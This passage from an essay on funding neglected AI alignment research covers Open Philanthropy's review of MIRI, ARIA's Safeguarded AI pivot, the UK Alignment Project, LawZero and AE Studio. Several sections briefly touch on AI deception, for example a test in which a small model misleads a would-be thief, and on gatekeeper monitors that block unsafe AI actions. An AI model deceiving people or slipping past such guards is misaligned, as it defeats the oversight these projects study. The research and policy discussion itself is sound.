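The foundation could also test verification cheaply. It might pay a team to prove the same simple property for increasingly large models and measure how quickly the required computation grows, rather than rely on the applicants' claims.

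Suppose the foundation is considering 20 neglected approaches, each with a 5 percent chance of being promising. If a reviewer who is right 57 percent of the time approves one, its chance rises only to 6.5 percent. A good result in a trial that is right 80 percent of the time raises it to 17 percent. At $100,000 each, trials of all 20 would cost $2 million, a fifth of the price of the full verification project.

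### Picking winners and adding variety

A funder who wants to pick winners has to know which approach is most likely to succeed. Adding useful variety takes less foresight, because the funder only has to find approaches that might work where the popular ones fail.

Suppose the AI companies share an approach to making their systems reliable that has a 60 percent chance of working. Another $10 million spent on it might raise that to 61 percent. Spending the money on an unrelated approach with only a 5 percent chance of working would raise the chance that at least one approach works to 62 percent, because it helps in the 40 percent of cases where the companies fail. So the foundation should fund the unrelated approach, even though it will probably fail. This holds even if the foundation's 5 percent estimate is almost double the true figure, since the unrelated approach is the better choice at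 anything above 2.5 percent.

The calculation depends on the two approaches failing for different reasons. If the companies' approach fails because nobody can write down what a safe system should do, verification will probably fail too, because it needs a written specification. Verification might then have a 1 percent chance of working when the companies' approach fails, and funding it would add less than spending more on the companies' approach. The foundation therefore still has to consider why the companies' approach might fail, which may be easier than predicting which approach will succeed.

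Klinger and colleagues recommend patient investment in what they call runner-up techniques, which perform worse today but might matter later. They point out that such techniques can also contribute parts. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with a traditional way of searching through possible moves. A verification project could likewise fail at its main aim and still leave behind tools that others use. (AlphaGo is, of course, a success chosen in hindsight.)

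They also suggest borrowing from the economist Martin Weitzman's work on conserving species. A funder would consider how much activity an approach has now and whether that is close to the minimum it needs to survive. An approach that is about to disappear would then have a stronger claim to funding than one that is merely unpopular. The foundation can check this without predicting whether the research will succeed, by counting the people who still work on verification, asking whether they are training students, and finding out what they would do without the grant.

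A project's difference from what companies do is a poor reason on its own to fund it, since companies pass over countless bad ideas. Applicants who know that a funder rewards difference will also learn to describe ordinary work as unusual. Reviewers still have to reject both kinds of proposal.

If funders can screen out the weakest proposals, their money may help even when they cannot rank the rest. The verification project needed a 2 percent chance of success to be worth its cost to society. Suppose the proposals that pass a basic check have the same costs and benefits as that project and average a 5 percent chance. The foundation could then choose among them at random and fund research worth, on average, two and a half times its cost.

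Bryan and Williams report an estimate by Jones and Summers that the average return to society from research and development is at least 20 percent, so a funder whose choices were no better than average would do well. But the average covers research that companies and governments had reasons to choose, and neglected approaches could do much worse.

Funding long shots makes it harder to know whether the researchers are trying. Bryan and Williams explain that researchers have less reason to work hard if they are paid the same whether or not the research succeeds, and that the funder cannot observe effort directly. When most projects are expected to fail, it is hard to tell from a failure whether the team worked hard. The foundation could release the money in stages and require the team to publish what it tried, including the attempts that failed.

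Funding a variety of approaches also suits a small budget. Another $10 million makes little difference to an approach on which companies already spend billions, but it might double the work on a neglected one. This eases the scale problem, at least for research that doesn't need thousands of chips.

A low chance of success makes the incentive problem worse. If a programme director makes ten independent grants, each with a 5 percent chance of success, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten will fail. Even if every grant was worth making, the director would probably have no successes to show the board.

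## How public and philanthropic funders have chosen AI and alignment approaches

A funder of AI research usually has to choose an approach years before anyone can tell whether it works. Governments and charities have made such choices since the 1980s. Several have published their reasons, so outsiders can see what they expected, whom they asked and when they changed their minds.

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, which frightened American companies into paying for Cyc. The ministry chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. A computer can follow many such chains of reasoning at once, so the project also set out to build parallel machines to run these programs. The project spent roughly $400 million over ten years.

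The engineers built working machines, but the makers of ordinary computers sold far more and could afford to improve their chips every year or two. By 1992 the special machines had lost their advantage. The ministry had picked a style of programming and the hardware to suit it a decade ahead, and the plan depended on both choices being right.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, considered funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research was as hard to judge as the verification proposal. MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year, and another $1.5 million a year would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It worked mainly on Agent Foundations, a programme of mathematical research on how a reliable AI system should reason. This work didn't fit neatly into any academic field, so few people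 were clearly qualified to assess it.

MIRI picked five of its best results from the previous 18 months for Open Philanthropy to review. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, because a large grant would pay for more people like them. Four of the results were written papers. Two of four technical advisers read each paper and judged how far such work would reduce the risks from advanced AI, while seven computer science professors and a graduate student judged the papers on technical grounds. The fifth result was still confidential, so only one adviser and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research was supposed to matter. The advisers and three Open Philanthropy staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

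Most of the results concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that a long enough calculation would settle. For example, nobody knows the digit of pi in position 10^100. A sensible person gives 7 a one in ten chance, but standard probability theory allows only zero or one, because the answer already follows from the definition of pi. One of MIRI's papers gave a method that respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of the ten possible digits never add up to more than one. Another gave a method that learns from patterns, so that after seeing many digits it would assign 5 and 3 equal probability. Soares (2016), who was MIRI's director, writes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. He was interested in the conflict between the simple ways of doing the two jobs. The confidential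 result, called logical induction, grew out of attempts to combine them.

The remaining paper was closer to formal verification. It concerned a program that may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version may then replace itself under the same rule, and so on. Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently rich logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't prove that whatever its own logic approves is sound. The paper avoided this problem by assuming that a certain number of extremely large sets exist. Each generation uses up one of them, so a program that starts with ten can go through ten rounds of checking.

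### What the reviewers thought

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of the self-checking paper calls its results an important milestone and estimates that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also notes that MIRI hadn't tried the method on any real program that updates itself.

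The paper on respecting logical relations did worse. One outside reviewer pointed out that the number of steps its method takes grows double-exponentially as the answer gets more refined. (If that means 2^(2^n) steps, the number has more than 300 digits by the tenth refinement.) Someone who has to stop early also can't tell how good the current answer is. Another reviewer wanted a natural example where the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Soares conceded the lack of examples. He didn't mind the slowness, because the existing ideal theories of reasoning can't be computed at all, and he wanted a theory for understanding reasoning, not a program to run.

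Before sending the papers out, Open Philanthropy had asked Soares to forecast the reviews.

| Subject of the paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviews: bad / middling / good | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting logical relations | 20% / 60% / 20% | Competent but unimpressive |
| Learning from patterns | 35% / 57% / 8% | Competent but unimpressive |
| Approximating hard calculations | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
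| Programs that check their successors | 25% / 65% / 10% | Impressive |

MIRI had warned that reviewers with so little time were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made progress. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence. If a valuable paper has an 80 percent chance of leaving a reviewer unimpressed, as Soares's first forecast implies, and we assume a 95 percent chance for a worthless one, the Bayes factor is 0.84. An unimpressed reviewer would then lower a 20 percent estimate that the paper is valuable only to about 17 percent.

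But any applicant with weak work could give the same warning. MIRI at least gave it in advance and with numbers, though the outcome is slight evidence against it. Soares expected most readers not to understand the self-checking paper, but the one outside reader Open Philanthropy found for it understood it well and admired it. This suggests that a qualified reviewer could recognise good work of this kind.

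Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, objected to Open Philanthropy's test, which asked outside reviewers how hard the results would be to reproduce. In comments that Soares attached to his reply, Yudkowsky argues that any technique people can really use in a safe AI system will have a simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer will think "Oh I could have thought of that." He takes difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI is still confused. A funder that rewards difficulty would get more of it. That worry fits the prediction experiment in which specialists leaned toward the more mathematical idea when it was the losing one. But simplicity is no easier to reward, since most simple ideas have little substance.

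The advisers disagreed less about the mathematics than about the future. Two of them reviewed the self-checking paper. One rated it "fairly typical" of safety research in its promise, and the other "less promising than usual". Both doubted that practical AI systems would reason by proving theorems. The more favourable adviser thought that most safety research depends on some unlikely assumption about how AI will develop, and that MIRI's work would be unusually relevant if its own assumption held. The less favourable one thought that even in that case there would be easier ways round the problem. (Soares replied that MIRI had tried one of the suggested ways and found that it didn't help.)

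An adviser who reviewed the paper on logical relations gave an example of research they would have preferred. A popular method of training AI systems by reward was known to make them overestimate how well things would go. Researchers found a correction and then showed that it improved real systems. Funders can easily recognise this kind of progress because the fault and the improvement can both be measured.

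The advisers compared MIRI's output across the five results to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, all the leading systems use deep learning, so the advisers' scepticism has proved fairly well founded.

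But the advisers' doubts aren't independent of the companies' neglect of such work, because two of the four advisers, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, later helped to found Anthropic. A foundation that treats the same objection from advisers like these and from AI companies as separate evidence is partly counting one judgement twice. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

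### Why the money went up

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and recommended a single grant of $500,000. It thought one could argue for any amount from zero to the full sum, and it chose one that would signal its attitude accurately. Some of its reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem in detail, had helped other useful people and projects get started, and had spent a lot of staff time on the review. The grant alone therefore does not show that Open Philanthropy endorsed Agent Foundations.

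The officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants took AI researchers' lack of interest in MIRI's work as evidence against it, applying the efficient-neglect reply to academics. He reasoned that if they had ignored MIRI because it was outside the universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style, the reviewers would have misdescribed its papers or dismissed them. Instead, the reviewers mostly described the papers accurately, and some admired parts of them. He estimated about a 10 percent chance that the work, even if fully developed, would significantly help people build aligned systems. He still wanted some of it to continue, partly because hardly anyone else would fund it.

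In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was one enthusiastic review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

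Relying on one review is risky because a funder that keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast. If every qualified reader has a 10 percent chance of loving work that leads nowhere, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one reader in twelve will love it. But averaging opinions is a poor way to find ideas with a small chance of a large success. Eleven readers who see no use for an idea may all be missing the same thing, and the one who has mastered it may be right that it has such a chance. Open Philanthropy could defend its decision if both the enthusiast's reasons and reputation persuaded it, but its account of the grant mentions mostly the reputation.

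### MIRI's own verdict

The larger grant was for general support, so MIRI could decide how to spend it. In the same year, MIRI began new research into building AI systems that people could align, and left much of it unpublished. It wanted to build these systems without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment companies use to train neural networks. Some of the grant may therefore have paid for unpublished work that the reviewers had not judged.

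In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares concluded that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The papers Open Philanthropy reviewed belonged to the older programme, so his conclusion does not apply to them.

In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The praise deserves somewhat less weight because it appeared in a thread about donations, though the employee also acknowledged a failure.

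By then MIRI had lost faith in the alignment field as a whole, as well as in its own research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo (2024), its new chief executive, considers it very unlikely that the field will progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. If he is right, nearly every alignment grant has a low chance of complete success, so funders can't distinguish much between grants on that basis.

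Open Philanthropy's two grants totaled $4.25 million. They funded some well-regarded theory and at least one project that failed. Whether they were good value depends mostly on how much the work influenced other researchers, which nobody measured.

### ARIA changes course

The foundation's verification proposal has a public counterpart in Britain, the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA backs programmes that could change what people think possible, could bring large benefits, and are "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA’s intervention". Neglect by others is therefore one of ARIA's conditions for funding. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027.

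ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, with mathematical guarantees of safety, in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as energy networks and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would stand between the AI system and the world. ARIA hoped that a convincing demonstration would help build international agreement that people should use powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

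A guarantee of this kind starts with a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. It then needs a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Finally, it needs evidence that the system meets the specification, in a form that a small trusted program can check.

A direct proof of stability may be infeasible for a neural network that controls a power grid. Ammann describes the alternative of finding a compact mathematical object whose existence implies stability. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity a little like energy. If it keeps falling after any disturbance, the grid must settle down again. Finding such a function can be very hard, so the plan is to have AI search for one. Checking a candidate is much easier and doesn't require trusting the AI that found it.

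ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's money, to a single non-profit organisation that would develop AI systems for this work. It first offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals. ARIA's (2025) call for those proposals closed on 1 October 2025, and work was due to start at the beginning of 2026.

The agency then abandoned the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive "by default". He told two colleagues that he would probably pick none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once, which hadn't occurred to Dalrymple as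 an option so late in the process. The chief executive agreed in a single conversation.

ARIA, a public funder, noticed that companies were about to supply what it had planned to buy and stopped before making the award, which doubters say public funders don't do. Three or four people could make this decision because ARIA gives its programme directors unusual freedom. That freedom also means that a director's mistake would meet little resistance, and the agency's own interview is not a neutral account of how well the decision turned out.

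The episode also counts against the original judgement that this part of the work needed ARIA. Dalrymple had expected the neglect to last, but companies filled the gap as a by-product of improving their models' general ability. In Acemoglu's model, too, a neglected technology advances through progress in the popular one. A foundation that pays for a verification team to train its own AI model might also find that companies fill the gap anyway.

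### Cybersecurity first

By May 2026, Nora Ammann, formerly the programme's technical specialist, was its director. ARIA had moved the £18 million into tools for writing, storing and checking proofs, which it will release as open source. It had concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead, starting with software security. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

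An earlier American military programme set a precedent by building software with formally verified parts. The software held up when experts attacked it, including on a crewed helicopter. Ammann writes that the obstacle is that proofs have required disproportionately more effort as systems get larger. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from May, set up blue teams to build and verify components and a red team to attack them. In September ARIA opened a further call for blue teams, with applications judged every quarter, and reserved the right to make no awards in any round. Blue teams work in eight-week sprints, so a team will learn within months whether an attacker can break its verified component. Soares had no comparable test for logical induction. Dalrymple cited faster feedback and the need to have an effect sooner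 among his reasons for the change.

The price is a change in what ARIA is trying to verify. AI used to be the thing that needed a gatekeeper. In the new plan AI mostly does the proving, and the thing it proves correct is often ordinary software. The tools should still handle systems that contain a neural network, such as the grid controller, but that is a long way from proving how a general-purpose AI model will behave. Since investors might also pay for verified software, ARIA may have moved toward work that needs a public agency less. (Much of the programme is shared infrastructure, which a company would have trouble charging for.)

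ARIA changed course because AI was improving quickly and agreement between governments looked less likely. Neither reason concerns whether the mathematics works, so the foundation shouldn't treat the change as evidence that proofs about AI models are impossible. The applicants should apply to ARIA if they want to verify code, but its move leaves more room for them if they plan to work on verifying AI models.

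Nobody can yet say how well the programme has done. By May 2026 it had committed all its money for tools but still had some left for applications. Ammann expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme ends. That is reasonable for infrastructure, but it makes the programme hard to judge in 2027. She also lists an assumption that ARIA keeps checking: that the AI systems doing the proving will stay reasonably easy to steer until 2030.

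### Company money in a public fund

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025. It published a list of research areas, from complexity theory and game theory to interpretability, and asked for proposals in any of them. This let mathematicians and economists who had never worked on AI see where they might help. The institute still had to decide which problems to list, but a poor choice would waste a few grants, whereas Japan's ministry had committed to one approach for a decade.

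In February 2026 the British government announced the first 60 grants and said the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI had given £5.6 million of it, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were also among the supporters.

OpenAI said that its money would pay for more of the projects the institute had already vetted and would not influence the selection. That rules out direct interference, but the institute's staff could still avoid research they know makes AI companies uncomfortable, because the institute will want contributions to later rounds. For example, building misbehaving models to study them may alarm the public and embarrass the companies. Outsiders could watch whether the fund supports such research as readily as work on making chatbots more helpful. The institute could better resist this pressure if the companies committed their money for several years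 and had no say in renewals.

When a company does little research in an area but pays outsiders to do it, the company presumably doesn't consider the area hopeless. It may think the results will be useful to everyone and that no single company should bear the cost, which is Arrow's argument put into practice. Or it may be buying goodwill, and OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution is a small sum for the company.

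### Funding a person, and funding unpopular ideas

LawZero is a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy. Like LeCun, with whom he shared the Turing Award, Bengio thinks the companies are building the wrong kind of system. He wants a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and takes no actions of its own. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, including the statement that another AI system's next action will cause serious harm. Software could then block any action whose estimated risk was too high.

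Companies have a commercial reason to prefer agents, because customers will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that gives probabilities. At its launch, LawZero had a published argument for its design but no working system, so donors had to judge the argument and Bengio himself. His reputation is good evidence that he can do research but weaker evidence for this design, since equally eminent researchers favour others. Once LawZero has a working guard, though, people can test it on records of what agents did and check whether the actions it rated dangerous were in fact dangerous.

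AE Studio, an American software company that spends some of its profits on alignment, deliberately looks for neglected approaches. It asked alignment researchers which promising ideas too few people were pursuing, then tried some of them. The best known is self-other overlap. An AI model's internal activity differs when it processes statements about itself and about someone else. AE Studio trained models to make the two patterns of activity more alike, on the theory that deceiving someone requires keeping them distinct. It reported that one small model's deceptive answers fell from about 74 percent to 17 percent in a simple test where the model could mislead a would-be thief.

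Asking many researchers for neglected ideas costs little and avoids depending on one person's taste. It also screens the ideas, since someone who knows the field thought each one worth mentioning. The deception result is encouraging but narrow. Chen and colleagues' agents found that improvements on a single benchmark didn't carry over to others, and a model that tells the truth about a burglary may still deceive in a very different situation.

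### Tractable work and the hard problem

Some alignment researchers think charitable funders share companies' fault of preferring work that produces results soon. They compare the field to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. They think the hard problem is making AI systems safe once they are much more capable than people, and that most funded work improves present systems with methods that will no longer matter by then.

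Grant funding could shift alignment research toward approaches that quickly produce something to show, without anybody intending it. In a hypothetical case, one researcher spends a few months on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She comes to understand why the problem is so hard, sees that she has made no progress, and leaves for a job in policy. Another researcher spends the same months on debate between AI systems and produces a small demonstration. Only he has anything to put in a grant report. After several rounds of funding, the field consists mostly of people like him, and newcomers learn from them what alignment research is.

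Defenders of tractable work reply that nobody has shown debate to be a dead end. They acknowledge theoretical objections to it, but say that engineers often overcome objections that looked fatal, and that giving up at the first difficulty isn't a sign of depth. They also cite GPT-2, which many academics saw as a trick with no bearing on real intelligence, but which turned out to be an early step toward much more capable systems. Work on small present-day models might also prove to be a useful early step.

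The best argument from funders who favor empirical work is that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning when they get no sign that they have gone wrong. A researcher whose method fails on a real model finds out that week, while a theorist can spend years on a mistaken assumption, and a funder can spend years supporting that work.

However, feedback is only useful if it concerns the right question. The debate researcher can test whether a judge reaches the right answer more often with two small models arguing than with one, but not what will happen when the debaters are far cleverer than the judge. The theorists may be studying the right systems but have no way of checking their answers, while the experimenters can check theirs well, but on systems that may turn out to be irrelevant. Which group a funder should favour depends on how much future systems will resemble present ones,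 and Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about this in 2016.

The theorists like to mention Einstein, who took about ten years to get from his first puzzle about light to special relativity. A funder who reviewed him every two years would have seen little reason to renew his funding. But the funder would have seen just as little progress from the many people who worked on a problem for ten years and never solved it. People remember only the successes, and the same is true of the approaches that companies passed over.

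### When nobody can see whether a grant worked

In most fields, funders eventually learn how their choices turned out, such as whether a drug helped patients. Funders of alignment research may not. An alignment method may pass every available test and still fail on a later, more capable system, and no one can test it on that system in advance. If nothing goes wrong, people will disagree about whether the method prevented harm or there was never any danger.

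Research taste, the ability to predict which research will succeed, is hard for alignment funders to acquire because people learn it by making many predictions and seeing the results. An alignment funder makes perhaps ten significant grants a year and may wait a decade for an uncertain answer about whether each one succeeded. Ten years after Open Philanthropy's review, informed people still disagree about how valuable Agent Foundations was.

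It is hard to tell which programme officers are good at choosing grants. Suppose an ordinary officer picks successes 5 percent of the time and an excellent one 10 percent, which would double the value of every dollar. By the usual statistical standards, identifying the better officer would require results from about 430 grants by each. At ten grants a year, that takes 43 years, longer than most careers, plus the wait for the last results. Funders will therefore judge officers by things that show sooner, such as citations, the standing of their grantees, and whether colleagues admire their choices, so an officer who wants to keep the job will choose what other funders choose.

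The government-failure argument applies fully here, since a funder that can't see its mistakes can't correct them. But companies have no better opportunity than funders do to develop good judgment about alignment. They learn quickly whether customers like a product, but get almost no feedback about whether their methods will control much more capable systems. Neither companies' neglect of an approach nor a foundation's enthusiasm for it should therefore be treated as strong evidence about its merits.

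Funders can still collect some feedback while the research is under way. ARIA pays people to attack what its teams have verified. Open Philanthropy had Soares write down his forecasts, so everyone could later see where he had misjudged his readers. Anyone judging the verification proposal could ask the applicants for a forecast about the research itself. Before starting, they would predict how fast the computation for a proof will grow as the AI model gets larger. It would be clear within a year whether they understand their method, but it would take much longer to learn whether their specification left out something important.
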